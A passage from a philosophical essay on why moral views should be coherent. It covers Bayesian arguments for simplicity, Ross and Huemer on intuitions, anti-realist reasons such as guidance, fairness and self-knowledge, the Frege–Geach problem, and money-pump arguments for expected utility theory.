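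A person learns much more from a contradiction between two particular claims. Suppose the person in Smith's abortion example was 99% sure of each of her two views and saw no connection between them. On those figures, there was a 0.99% chance that only the first was mistaken, a 0.99% chance that only the second was, and a 0.01% chance that both were. Once she realises that the views cannot both be true, only those three possibilities remain. Each view is now slightly more than 50% likely to be mistaken, up from 1%, so she has an excellent reason to reconsider both.

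She does not yet have a reason to give up one of them in particular, and a person can remove a contradiction by dropping the wrong claim. The holder of the first system could make it consistent by giving up the claim that torturing animals for fun is wrong. She would then have 98 truths and one falsehood, and would be further from the truth than before. If truth is the aim, the point of removing a contradiction is to get rid of the falsehood behind it.

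### Simplicity and depth

Philosophers who build moral theories usually want more than consistency. They also want simplicity, meaning few basic principles and moral concepts, and depth, meaning principles far enough removed from particular cases to explain why particular acts are right or wrong. The connection between these features and truth is harder to see than the connection between consistency and truth. Sober (2026) points out in *Ockham's Razor* that people find simple theories beautiful and easy to understand, but that this does not make simplicity relevant to whether a theory is true.

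Zhao argues that if moral realism holds, simplicity and depth are also signs of truth. He begins with Sober's argument about science, which is based on work by Hans Reichenbach. If two students hand in identical essays, they might have written the essay together, or each might have happened to write it alone. The first explanation is simpler because it involves one cause instead of two. It is also far more probable, because identical essays are unsurprising if the students worked together and almost impossible if they didn't.

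The argument relies on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. To compare two hypotheses, we multiply the odds between them before the evidence (the prior odds) by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

Zhao applies this to morality. Suppose injuring people, breaking promises, failing to return kindness and other kinds of act are all wrong. A pluralist like Ross thinks each is wrong for its own reason and nothing deeper unites them. The rival, unitary hypothesis is that they are all wrong because of a single feature, perhaps that they cause suffering.

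If there are *n* possible duties and they are independent of one another, each might or might not be real, so there are 2^*n* possible patterns of moral fact. Only one of these is the actual pattern. If there are *m* features that might be the one that matters, the unitary hypothesis allows only *m* patterns, one for each feature. Zhao concludes that the actual pattern is much more probable on the unitary hypothesis. He doesn't put numbers into the formula, but it is easy to do so. With ten duties and ten features:

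- On pluralism, the probability of the actual pattern is 1 in 2^10, or 1/1024.
- On the unitary hypothesis, it is 1/10.
- The likelihood ratio is 1024/10, or about 102 to 1 in favour of the unitary hypothesis.

Someone who began by thinking pluralism 100 times as probable as the unitary hypothesis would now think them about equally probable. Someone who began at 1,000 to 1 would still favour pluralism by almost 10 to 1. With twenty duties instead of ten, the likelihood ratio would be more than 100,000 to 1.

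These figures depend on Zhao's undefended assumption that all the patterns are equally probable. For pluralism, this means giving each duty, such as the duty to keep promises, a 50% chance of being real. Pluralists don't think of duties as matters of chance. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, says that the general principles of duty are self-evident to a mature and attentive person, as mathematical axioms are, and that they belong to the nature of any universe containing moral agents. If he is right, the 1,024 patterns are not equally probable.

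This matters even for a pluralist who doesn't go as far as Ross. The table below keeps the ten duties independent and varies only how probable each one is if pluralism is true. The probability of the pattern if the unitary hypothesis is true stays at 10%.

| Probability of each duty, given pluralism | Probability of all ten | Which hypothesis the pattern favours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 0.1% | Unitary, by about 102 to 1 |
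| 70% | about 2.8% | Unitary, by about 3.5 to 1 |
| 79% | about 9.5% | Almost neither |
| 90% | about 35% | Pluralism, by about 3.5 to 1 |

Zhao could reply that the hypothesis that there are many kinds of duty does not by itself specify which ones, so a pluralist who thinks promise-breaking was always likely to be wrong is already using the facts that the two hypotheses are supposed to explain. That is a reasonable complaint against a pluralist who chooses her probabilities after seeing the pattern. It is less convincing against Ross, who thinks that anyone who understands what a promise is can see that it creates a duty, whether or not they have heard of pluralism.

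The argument also depends on how we count *n*, the duties, and *m*, the features that might be the single one that matters. Breaking a promise to a friend and breaking a promise to a stranger could count as one kind of act or two, and each extra duty doubles the likelihood ratio. A pluralist will answer that those two duties are hardly independent, but then someone has to decide which duties are. The candidate features could include many implausible ones, such as being done on a Tuesday. If all of them count and are equally probable, *m* could exceed 1,024, and the ten duties would then favour pluralism. So the argument works only for someone who already has views about which features are serious candidates and which duties are separate.

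Philosophers also disagree more broadly about whether scientific reasons for preferring simple theories carry over to philosophy. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, reports that Michael Huemer, in 2009, and Sober, in 2015, both reached negative conclusions. Zhao draws his scientific argument from Sober's 2015 book. Bradley (2018), in *Philosophers Should Prefer Simpler Theories*, argues that Huemer is mistaken. None of this shows that Zhao's argument fails, because the part about likelihoods applies wherever there are facts to explain and probabilities to assign. But the example of the identical essays is convincing because everyone knows roughly how often students write the same thing by accident, and nobody has comparable knowledge about duties.

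### How much to revise

So far both hypotheses have fitted the moral facts perfectly. In practice people have only their moral judgements, which may be wrong, and the simpler theory usually conflicts with more of them. Zhao says that whether to accept such a theory anyway depends on how strongly simplicity and depth indicate truth, how probable one thought simple theories were beforehand, and how reliable one takes ordinary moral judgements to be.

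The second of these helps explain a division among realists. Moral naturalists, who think that ethics describes part of the natural world, tend to expect simple explanations because the natural world often has them. Non-naturalists think the moral domain is separate from nature and have less reason to expect it to be simple. Zhao observes that many of them reject unified theories altogether.

The ten-duty example shows how much the third consideration can matter. We can return to Zhao's equal probabilities and suppose that the best unitary theory agrees with nine of our ten judgements and contradicts the tenth, while the other nine candidate theories fit badly enough to ignore. If each judgement is 90% reliable, our judgements still favour the unitary hypothesis by about 4 to 1. If each is 99.9% reliable, they favour pluralism by about 10 to 1, because the best unitary theory can be true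 only if we have made a mistake that we hardly ever make.

Ross is close to the second position. He asks us to imagine that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. A theory whose only principle is to produce the most good implies that we should break the promise. Ross thinks this treats promises too lightly, and considers it "more important that our theory fit the facts than that it be simple". He says he has tried to give up the belief that promises bind us independently of their results, and can't. Being asked to drop it for the sake of a theory seems to him like being asked to disown one's experience of beauty because a theory says only certain things can be beautiful.

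Ross thinks we know the general principles, such as that promises create a duty, but have only probable opinions about what to do when duties conflict. He calls the moral convictions of thoughtful people "the data of ethics" and compares them to sense perceptions, some of which are illusions. Just as we reject a perception when it conflicts with more accurate ones, we should reject a conviction when it conflicts with others that survive reflection better. Ross therefore tells the moral theorist to eliminate any contradictions among these convictions, but he refuses to give up a firm conviction for anything else a theorist might want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, Sidgwick, by contrast, thought that philosophers should seek unity of principle even if it meant revising common-sense morality.

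Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, shares most of Ross's metaethics, including the view that there are objective moral truths and that people know them through intuition, but he trusts intuitions much less. Cultures that practised slavery or infanticide presumably had different intuitions about them from ours. Natural selection would have favoured the belief that we owe far more to our own children than to strangers, whether or not it is true. Self-interest and strong emotion distort our judgement about other things, so they probably distort our moral judgement too. Huemer therefore advises people to give little weight to intuitions that flatter their own society, promote reproduction or benefit themselves, and he expects the result to differ a good deal from common-sense morality.

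Huemer thinks that even if only a third of our moral intuitions were accurate, we might be able to pick them out because they would fit together and the rest would not. He supports this with an analogy about coherence in the richer sense of mutual support. A detective separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two report the same licence plate number, and the other four report four different numbers. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective can still be confident of the number that two of them gave, because the chance that any two would hit on the same wrong number at random is about one in 145 million.

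The analogy depends on the witnesses not having spoken to one another. If a friend of the robbers had told three of them the same false number, the largest group in agreement would be wrong. Moral biases often produce agreement in a similar way. A society's prejudices about women, for example, may fit together well because they all serve the same people. Huemer accepts that biases push intuitions in particular directions, so he wants to screen intuitions for bias as well as look for a set that fits together. Agreement among moral beliefs is evidence of truth only if something other than a shared bias is likely to have produced it.

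One of Huemer's examples shows how two realists might respond to the same contradiction. Many people think it can be wrong to harm one person in order to give somebody else a slightly larger benefit. Now imagine two acts that affect only Ann and Bob (the names are added here). The first costs Ann 1 unit of wellbeing and gives Bob 2. The second costs Bob 1 unit and gives Ann 2. Anyone who does both leaves each of them 1 unit better off. Three claims now look plausible:

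1. Each act is wrong, because it harms one person for a slightly greater benefit to another.
2. Doing both acts is not wrong, because both people gain and nobody loses overall.
3. If it is wrong to do one thing and wrong to do another, it is wrong to do both.

They cannot all be true. Huemer gives special weight to formal principles like the third, which limit moral theories without evaluating anything in particular. It is hard to see how evolution or self-interest could have given us such a principle. He therefore thinks that cases like this one could justify giving up the first claim, though he leaves the matter open. Someone with Ross's confidence in ordinary judgements would be more inclined to doubt the third claim, or to say that the first act stops being a wrongful harm once the second makes up for it. Both responses remove the contradiction, and both are attempts to find the truth.

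Huemer also argues that anti-realists cannot revise their moral views this heavily. He calls an intuition biased when something has led it away from the truth, and anti-realists do not believe there is a moral truth. In his view, they can only look for the consistent system closest to the attitudes they or their society already have.

### Whether expressivists can borrow the argument

Some expressivists will object that they do believe in moral truth. Blackburn and Gibbard are *quasi-realists*, who try to justify talking as realists do while keeping the expressivist account of what moral statements are. But they use "true" only in the thin sense.

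A quasi-realist can say, as Bennett does, that an inconsistent morality is not true. But on her account, she is then only rejecting some part of that morality, and Bennett wanted an explanation of why accepting all of it would be bad. She can also use logic in moral argument. Bennett thinks that if someone condemns torturing babies for fun in every possible circumstance and learns that John did it, they can validly infer that John did something wrong, even if neither moral judgement is true or false. This allows deduction without moral truth, but it does not explain what is wrong with a person who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion.

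Zhao considers whether quasi-realists could at least adopt his argument for simplicity and depth by restating it without mentioning moral facts. The claim would then be that injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness are more likely to all be wrong if the unitary hypothesis holds than if pluralism does. This requires people to have degrees of belief in moral claims that obey the rules of probability. Zhao has three doubts about whether quasi-realists can meet this requirement.

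The first comes from the philosopher Michael Smith. Attitudes like disapproval vary only in strength, and expressivists already use strength to explain how seriously wrong someone thinks an act is. A person who disapproves of murder more than theft thinks murder is worse. That leaves nothing to represent how *sure* she is. She may be certain that jumping a queue is slightly wrong, and unsure whether abortion is gravely wrong or not wrong at all. In reply, Nicholas Makins has suggested that a person's confidence in a moral claim is the degree to which her attitudes are free of ambivalence.

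Zhao's second doubt is that, even if Makins is right, it is unclear what attitude a *conditional* degree of belief would be. The argument requires such degrees of belief, such as how confident someone is that breaking promises is wrong, supposing the unitary hypothesis is true. Zhao's third doubt is that nobody has shown why freedom from ambivalence should obey the rules of probability, including Bayes' rule.

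Zhao says that these doubts are not conclusive, and the first two may prove too much. Ordinary people are unsure about moral questions, and they wonder how likely one moral claim is if another is true. Quasi-realists have to explain this whatever they think about simplicity. If they can't, their view is in trouble even if nobody asks them to justify a preference for unified theories. If they can, the same explanation may also work here. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists no works citing Zhao's article, though its lists may be incomplete.

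His third doubt is harder to set aside. Someone who is 70% confident that abortion is wrong has to be 30% confident that it isn't, because the two probabilities add up to 100%. But it is not obvious why a person's wholeheartedness in opposing abortion and her wholeheartedness in tolerating it should add up to any fixed total.

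## Reasons for coherence that need no moral facts

### Guidance

An anti-realist who gives up the argument from truth can still point out that people use their moral views to decide what to do. Peter Smith says on AskPhilosophers that he can't cheerfully leave his views on killing and abortion inconsistent, because he wants them to guide him and inconsistent views don't. He adds that even someone whose morality is only a personal stance needs a definite stance, and that contradictory views leave her confused. Zhao attributes a similar argument to Allan Gibbard, who wrote in 1995 that an inconsistent moral theory fails at its function because it gives no clear guidance.

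Suppose a doctor accepts one rule that requires her to tell patients the truth about their illnesses and another that forbids her to frighten them. If the truth would frighten a patient, she breaks a rule whatever she does, so the rules don't help her choose. Agamemnon's two duties don't help him choose either, even if they don't contradict each other. Someone who wants guidance therefore has a reason to object to moral dilemmas, while someone who only wants true beliefs may not.

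Some contradictions do less damage. A woman who believes both that she may buy an expensive suit and that she may not can comply with both beliefs by not buying it, since a permission doesn't require her to buy it. She still has no answer to whether she may buy the suit. But she would also have no answer if she had no view about suits, and a system with gaps can be consistent. So the need for guidance is as much a reason to want a complete system as a consistent one.

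Zhao accepts that ordinary morality contains conflicts. He mentions Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who felt equally strong duties to join the French resistance and to stay at home with his ageing mother. He also mentions framing effects, in which people tend to think a policy is safe when told it has a 90% chance of success but risky when told it has a 10% chance of failure, so they may approve of it one day and oppose it the next.

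But he denies that this makes ordinary morality inconvenient to use. People make most everyday moral judgements quickly and without effort. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to his death to save five others, although philosophers still disagree about why. A simple theory can be much harder to apply. Someone who followed utilitarianism directly would have to work out the consequences of every act open to her, and utilitarians since Mill have advised people to follow easier rules instead.

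This is a good reply to anyone who recommends simple, deep theories for their convenience. It is a much weaker reply to the case for consistency, because Sartre's student isn't helped by the fact that most moral judgements are easy. But he needs to resolve only one conflict, and he can do that without rebuilding the rest of his morality. Carlsmith suggests that an anti-realist without general principles could likewise wait until a hard case arrives. He adds that people often have an intuition about what to do and want to know whether it is correct, and meeting the demand for guidance doesn't settle whether it is.

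One of Zhao's two other objections is that convenience seems to be the wrong kind of reason for a moral belief. Someone who thinks it is permissible to kill one person to save five does not justify this, even partly, by saying that the theory behind it is easy to use. This is a serious problem for an argument that picks out one moral view as the right one to hold. Smith's argument is more modest, since its conclusion is only that he should revise one of two views, and he decides which on other grounds.

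Zhao also argues that anti-realists have no way to trade convenience against fit. Realists can treat both simplicity and fit as evidence of truth, but anti-realists have no such common measure, so Zhao suggests that convenience may only break ties between theories that fit equally well. But people often weigh things without a common measure. Someone choosing a flat can decide that a sunny kitchen is worth a longer journey to work. The weighing is imprecise, but guidance still counts in a moral system's favour, even if other considerations can outweigh it. How much it counts depends on how often the system's contradictions come up. A contradiction about eating meat may trouble a person every day, while one about whether to sacrifice a daughter so that a fleet can sail probably never will.

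### Impossibility

Carlsmith thinks that weighing consistency against other values is the wrong response to an outright contradiction. Suppose a woman has decided to buy a suit and has also decided not to buy it. It would be odd to tell her to weigh the value of consistency, because she will either buy the suit or not, whatever she values. A policy of doing both, in Carlsmith's phrase, "just isn't a thing". He says the same about resolving to give everyone equal consideration while being especially helpful to one's friends, at least on reasonable ways of spelling those out. People who respond to a charge of inconsistency by saying they don't much mind it still can't keep everything they wanted, and no moral facts are needed to explain why.

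Nothing can outweigh this reason, because nobody can choose the contradictory policy. But that also means nobody has a contradictory policy, so there is none to rank below the consistent ones. The argument therefore supports something closer to the threshold reading of the ranking claim than to the strict reading. It does not rank a monstrous but consistent policy above anything a real person does.

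Real people do have contradictory beliefs, intentions they can't jointly carry out, and mistaken ideas about what their own policies are. In a second essay, *Seeing more whole*, Carlsmith gives an example using the three worlds from population ethics. A woman is asked to compare two of the worlds each day, and she gives the familiar answers. She prefers A+ to A on Monday, Z to A+ on Tuesday, and A to Z on Wednesday. On Thursday she says that only a crazy person would have circular preferences.

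Her listeners like every answer, and nobody takes any money from her. But no one could have the preferences she has described. If she later dismisses an argument about future generations because it might lead to Z, she may recommend her own policy instead as one that avoids such uncomfortable results, but that policy doesn't exist.

She is mistaken about herself, and an anti-realist can recognise that. An anti-realist can also tell someone with two incompatible intentions that she will fail at one of them. These criticisms rely on a small assumption that logic alone doesn't supply, namely that the person wants to succeed at what she is doing, or at least doesn't want to be wrong about it.

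Only Thursday's answer makes the woman's description impossible. If she took it back, she would have a circular ranking, which a person can act on. A person can also act on a principle with unexplained exceptions. It would be strange for a man to give money to every beggar he passes except those on the north side of the street, but he could easily do so for the rest of his life. Carlsmith notes that people who say they don't care about consistency often mean that they apply a principle with exceptions or treat similar cases differently. The impossibility argument gives a strict requirement, but it covers only strict contradictions.

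### Fairness

The beggars on the north side of the street could complain that the man is unfair to them. Zhao considers whether such a complaint could justify a general demand for unified moral theories, starting with an argument from Shelly Kagan's book *The Limits of Morality* (1991). Kagan objects to "dangling distinctions", which people treat as morally relevant although no more general distinction explains their relevance. He imagines a slaveholder who wonders when a gentleman must help the victim of a whipping, and finds that a principle mentioning skin colour matches his intuitions perfectly. As Kagan says, finding this principle does not justify it.

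Kagan uses the ban on dangling distinctions to attack the common view that doing harm is worse than letting it happen. He thinks nothing deeper explains why it would be worse, so we should conclude that it isn't. Zhao says it is unclear why Kagan rejects dangling distinctions, and that the reason might have to do with truth. But an anti-realist could reject them because they are unfair. If someone condemns Tom for breaking a promise to a friend and excuses Jane for doing the same thing in the same circumstances, she treats Tom unfairly unless she can justify the difference.

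A strict ban on arbitrary distinctions would lead to theories that are both deep and simple. To defend a distinction, a person would have to show that it is a special case of a broader one, then defend the broader one the same way, until she reached a few properties whose importance is self-evident. She would have to drop every distinction she couldn't defend, along with the principles that rely on it.

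Zhao's first objection is that many dangling distinctions don't seem arbitrary. Most people think it matters whether someone is a friend or a stranger, and when they learn that nothing deeper explains why, they tend to think it needs no explanation. The second objection is that people may be surer of a particular judgement than of the ban on such distinctions. Letting an innocent person drown is callous or cowardly, but drowning one on purpose is monstrous. If the ban implies that the two acts are equally bad, most people would rather give up the ban.

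His third objection is that the demand for deeper explanations must stop somewhere, as Kagan himself admits. Kagan's theory stops at the difference between doing as much good as possible and doing less, and nothing more general explains why that difference matters. If a theory may leave one distinction unexplained, anyone who makes the demand must explain why it may not leave five. They can't just answer that fewer unexplained distinctions are better, because that is a preference for simplicity, which the appeal to fairness was supposed to justify.

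A defender of fairness could require only that people be able to defend their distinctions to those who lose by them, whether or not a deeper principle explains those distinctions. A stranger can usually accept that I help my friends first, since he does the same for his, but a slave has no such reason to accept the slaveholder's rule. This weaker demand avoids the regress of explanations. However, it doesn't require a unified theory, since a system of many separate principles could meet it.

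Fairness is also a moral demand. It gives no reason to someone who doesn't value it, and people who do value it also care about other things, such as loyalty and mercy. So fairness gives people a reason for coherence that other values can outweigh, and it mainly supports one kind of coherence, judging similar cases alike. Zhao accepts that fairness would lead people to abandon some distinctions, making their morality somewhat more unified, but he doubts that it would bring them close to a theory like Kagan's.

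### Preference and self-knowledge

Some people want their moral views to form a system. Zhao quotes Bennett, who wants to be guided by general principles and thinks this comes from "my wish to be whole and interconnected in my person". Bennett also likes being able to understand some of his attitudes as parts or results of more general ones. He doesn't claim that the concept of morality requires this, or that he has discovered anything about the structure of reality.

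As Zhao says, this makes Bennett hard to criticise but gives nobody else a reason to join him. Zhao also thinks it is a poor basis for judging other people. He cites David Enoch's principle that when people's preferences conflict over something that affects several of them, they should look for an impartial solution. If a group of friends wants to go to the park and one of them wants to see a film, he shouldn't insist on the film. Zhao thinks someone behaves like a friend who insists if she becomes a utilitarian because she likes simple theories and then condemns others for refusing to kill one person to save five.

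This objection may apply too widely. If anti-realism is true, all moral judgements may depend on attitudes that other people don't share. Someone who opposed slavery in a society where nearly everyone approved of it had an unpopular attitude about how other people should behave, and she wasn't wrong to insist on it. Zhao could reply that this person cared about what happened to enslaved people, whereas a taste for simple theories isn't about anyone's suffering or freedom. That seems right, but then the problem is what the utilitarian prefers, and relying on a preference isn't enough by itself to condemn her.

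Carlsmith makes a related complaint from the anti-realist's side. If consistency or transitivity is just something a person happens to like, she has to weigh it against everything else she cares about. If she can keep her preferences transitive only by preferring Z to A, she may well ask how much she likes transitivity. Carlsmith thinks a bare liking for order is "too dry and thin" to compete with suffering, death and joy. Such a liking also can't explain why philosophers treat consistency as something that other values may never override.

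Carlsmith's own account, in *Seeing more whole*, is about taking responsibility for one's life. One of its three parts is understanding which combinations of views are possible, as in the example of the woman with four answers. Another is understanding what one is actually like. Carlsmith imagines a slave owner who believes that he treats all men equally and helps to found a country on that principle. If he treats all men equally, and Socrates is a man, then he treats Socrates equally. But Socrates is his slave. The man can conclude from this that he is mistaken about himself, but not yet that he should free Socrates.

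Some of Carlsmith's friends used to be utilitarians and now say that morality is a big mess. He sympathises with them, but he thinks they have lost something, because a utilitarian at least knew what she was working for. Someone who follows her intuitions from one case to the next can describe each choice without knowing what her choices add up to, so she isn't in a position to endorse or reject the result.

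The rest of the account concerns choosing what to be. A woman eating pork is horrified to hear about a man who keeps his dog for months in a crate too small for it to roll over in, beats it, and plans to kill and eat it. Then she remembers that farmers keep pigs in similar conditions, and finds that she feels little about them. She considers other animals and realizes she would be upset about a hippo. After some research, she concludes that she responds to the animals her culture treats as important.

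This theory may explain all her feelings so far, but she still has to decide whether to finish her meal. If she stops eating pork because pigs suffer, Carlsmith thinks it will be true that she cares about pigs, even if she never feels affection for them. In his view, a person's choices help determine what she values, so she can't learn everything about her values by studying her existing reactions.

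But self-knowledge doesn't require coherence. The woman might knowingly go on caring only about the animals her culture favours. Someone else might know that her preferences are circular and decide to keep them. Both would understand themselves without becoming more systematic. Carlsmith would probably not object, since he warns people against simplifying themselves to be easier to describe. He also says that examining one's life has to compete for time with things like jogging and practising public speaking. His account therefore gives a pro tanto reason to examine one's moral views. It counts most directly against hidden contradictions, because anyone who has one is wrong about what her views allow.

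### What makes attitudes inconsistent

All these reasons assume that some moral views contradict others. A realist can say that "stealing is wrong" and "stealing is not wrong" are inconsistent because they can't both be true. Expressivists think these sentences express attitudes, and it is less obvious why two attitudes would be inconsistent.

The difficulty is part of the Frege–Geach problem, which Peter Geach and John Searle raised independently in the 1960s. Schroeder (2008), in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, discusses this argument:

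1. Stealing is wrong.
2. If stealing is wrong, then murder is wrong.
3. So murder is wrong.

The argument is an instance of *modus ponens* and is plainly valid. According to expressivists, someone who asserts the first line expresses disapproval of stealing. Someone who asserts the second line may not disapprove of stealing, yet the words "stealing is wrong" must mean the same in both lines, or the conclusion wouldn't follow. R. M. Hare replied in 1970 that everyone has to explain how the meaning of a complex sentence depends on its parts, even for sentences about colours. Expressivists who accept his reply have to explain what attitude each complex sentence expresses, and why it is inconsistent to accept the two premises and reject the conclusion.

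Blackburn once proposed that the second line expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of stealing without disapproving of murder. Anyone who accepts both premises and doesn't disapprove of murder is then in a state she disapproves of. Mark van Roojen pointed out in 1996 that this makes too many arguments valid. On Blackburn's proposal, the second line expresses the same attitude as "It is wrong to disapprove of stealing without disapproving of murder", so that sentence should support the conclusion equally well, but it doesn't. If a tyrant were going to kill a hostage whenever somebody disapproved of stealing without disapproving of murder, it might be wrong to have that combination of attitudes, but this wouldn't show that murder is wrong. Someone in the state Blackburn describes is at odds with herself, like a person who thinks murder is wrong and commits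 it anyway, but she hasn't contradicted herself.

Most later work concentrates on the word "not", because it looks simpler. Schroeder (2006), in *How expressivists can and should solve their problem with negation*, distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In one, a person has the same attitude towards two incompatible things, such as believing that grass is green and believing that it isn't, or intending to go out tonight and intending to stay in. (Not every attitude works this way, since someone can consistently wonder whether it will rain and wonder whether it won't.) In the other, a person has two different attitudes towards the same thing, such as disapproving of stealing and tolerating it. Schroeder thinks expressivists may rely on conflicts of the first kind, because beliefs and intentions are clear examples, but need to explain conflicts of the second kind.

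Expressivists can't explain why moral judgments conflict by appealing to disapproval alone. Take whistling, which is neither wrong nor a duty, and suppose that "whistling is wrong" expresses disapproval of whistling. To get a conflict of the first kind, "whistling is not wrong" must express disapproval of something incompatible with whistling. By the same reasoning, "not whistling is not wrong" must express disapproval of something incompatible with *not* whistling. A person can do the first disapproved thing only if she isn't whistling and the second only if she is, so the two are incompatible. Anyone who thinks whistling is optional would disapprove of both, and so would be inconsistent, which is absurd.

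Expressivists usually say that "whistling is not wrong" expresses a separate attitude of tolerance, which conflicts with disapproval. Schroeder compares them to someone who believes that permissibility and impermissibility are distinct, unanalysable properties and that logic rules out anything having both. That person may be right, but hasn't explained why. The problem grows with more complex sentences. "Stealing is wrong and murder is wrong" seems to need a further attitude, and its negation another. Fairly simple sentences soon require thousands of attitudes, and nobody has explained why some of them conflict with others.

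Gibbard's answer starts from planning. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (2007), he observes that two people could agree on all the facts of empirical science and still disagree morally, for instance about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. In earlier work he modelled this sort of disagreement on conflict between plans. In *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, Schroeter and Schroeter give the example of a man who hasn't decided whether to court a woman. Once he decides to, he is committed to not intending anything inconsistent with that, such as staying away from her. If moral judgements are something like plans, they could conflict in the same way even if there are no moral facts.

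To extend this to "not", Gibbard imagines *hyperplanners*, who have a plan for every possible situation. Thinking that murder is wrong is a state consistent only with the hyperplanners who rule murder out, and thinking that it is not wrong is a state consistent only with the rest. Schroeder objects that this describes the second state, which expressivists need, without showing that anyone could be in it or explaining why it conflicts with the first.

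Another problem is that Gibbard's hyperplanners always plan either to do an act or not to do it, so any hyperplanner who doesn't rule out whistling plans to whistle. Believing that whistling isn't wrong then becomes the same as believing that it is a duty. Jamie Dreier has suggested allowing hyperplanners to be indifferent, meaning that they have decided it doesn't matter whether they whistle. That solves the problem with whistling, but it still doesn't explain why someone who disapproves of murder is in conflict with someone who is indifferent to it.

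Schroeder nevertheless believes expressivists can solve the problem, at least for a language with only normative terms. He traces the trouble to a lack of structure. "Jon thinks that whistling is wrong" has three places for a "not", and "Jon disapproves of whistling" has only two. Suppose instead that to think an act wrong is to intend to blame people for it. To think it not wrong could then be to intend *not* to blame them. These are the same attitude towards incompatible things, so they conflict in the familiar way. And a person can intend not to blame people for whistling and also intend not to blame them for keeping quiet. As it stands, the suggestion is too crude, since a forgiving mother may think her son did wrong without intending to blame him. Schroeder also warns of trouble with sentences like "stealing is wrong or grass is green", where "or" must keep its usual meaning while joining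 a moral claim to an ordinary one.

Other philosophers think Schroeder asks for too much explanation. Baker and Woods, in *How expressivists can and should explain inconsistency*, argue that realist theories of meaning face nearly identical difficulties, and that expressivists can appeal to a much wider range of conflicts between attitudes than Schroeder allows. Incurvati and Schlöder, in *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*, treat the conflict between assenting to a claim and dissenting from it as basic, and point out that a theory with only one basic attitude also has to assume an inconsistency somewhere. Bex-Priestley and Gamester (2023), in *Sidestepping the Frege–Geach Problem*, suggest that expressivists should explain what it is to *think* that two moral sentences are inconsistent, instead of explaining directly what makes them inconsistent.

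Which of these answers is right matters for the ranking claim, because they don't all give a person the same reason to avoid inconsistency. If assent and dissent simply conflict, she can admit that her moral views are inconsistent and still ask why she should mind. If moral judgements are plans, she already has part of an answer, because she can't carry out plans that conflict. (Some philosophers think intentions conflict only because intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. If they are right, expressivists can't use plans as an independent model.) The plan-based answer has the same limits as Carlsmith's argument from impossibility. It gives nobody a reason to abandon a circular ranking, so any such reason must come from elsewhere, perhaps from what she would lose by acting on the ranking.

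## Whether incoherent preferences cost their holder anything

Someone who prefers A+ to A, Z to A+, and A to Z can act on all three preferences, but she may lose money by doing so. Suppose she can decide which of the three worlds will exist, and the current plan is A. (She has to decide before any of the people exist, because once they do, going from Z back to A would mean removing a thousand people.) A trader offers to change the plan to A+ for a dollar. She prefers A+, so she pays. He then offers Z for a second dollar and A for a third, and she pays both times. The plan is now A again, she is three dollars poorer, and the trader can repeat the same offers.

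Philosophers call someone a money pump if their preferences lead them to pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they had at the start. In an example from 1955, a job applicant pays a dean $20 each time he exchanges one post for another, until he is back to the professorship he was first offered. The argument assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least a little to get the thing they prefer. Gustafsson notes in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that freely losing money is not irrational for someone who doesn't care about having more of it, so the payment must be something the person cares about, whether or not it is money.

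### What the argument is meant to prove

Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend expected utility theory. On this theory, a rational person's preferences among gambles are as if she gave each outcome a number, its utility, and ranked gambles by their average utility, weighted by probability. If a gamble's outcomes have utilities u₁, u₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, its expected utility is p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …. For example, an even chance of outcomes with utilities 10 and 4 has an expected utility of 7. For gambles with finitely many outcomes, anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms has preferences of this kind.

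| Axiom | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. | Being unable to compare an apple with an orange |
| Transitivity | If she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z. | Preferring A+ to A, Z to A+, and A to Z |
| Independence | If she prefers X to Y, she still does when each comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead. | Preferring $1 million for certain to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, but a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million |
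| Continuity | If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. | Refusing any risk of sudden death, however small, for a second candy bar |

Gustafsson thinks there are convincing money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity, he finds only a near money pump, in which the exploiter must accept a tiny risk of having to give something up.

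He claims that preferences are irrational if, in some possible situation, they would lead an otherwise rational person to pay for something she could have kept for free. She must know in advance which offers are coming, because a trader who knows more than his customer can cheat anybody. He does not predict that people with circular preferences will go broke.

### Planning ahead

That condition is a problem for the simple pump, which, as *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points out, works only on someone who treats each choice as her last. If the woman knows about all three offers, she can reason backwards. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with A at a total cost of three dollars. Refusing the second would leave her with A+ at a cost of one dollar, which she prefers. She therefore buys A+ and stops there, so she gets something for her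 dollar.

Gustafsson accepts this and designs a different series of offers. The woman again starts with A, and the trading ends as soon as she accepts one of these:

1. Pay a dollar and keep A.
2. Exchange A for Z.
3. Exchange A for A+.

She could keep A without paying by refusing all three offers. But she would accept the third offer, because she prefers A+ to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between Z and A+, and she would take Z. That makes the first offer a choice between Z and A with a dollar less, so she pays the dollar if she prefers A to Z by more than that. Looking ahead, which protected her from the first trader, leads her to pay the second. Gustafsson also describes a longer series of offers in which someone pays over $1,000,000 for what she already had, provided that small payments don't change her preferences.

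She might instead resolve at the outset to refuse every offer, and then do so, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. The difficulty comes at the third offer, when only A and A+ are left and she prefers A+ but has resolved to keep A.

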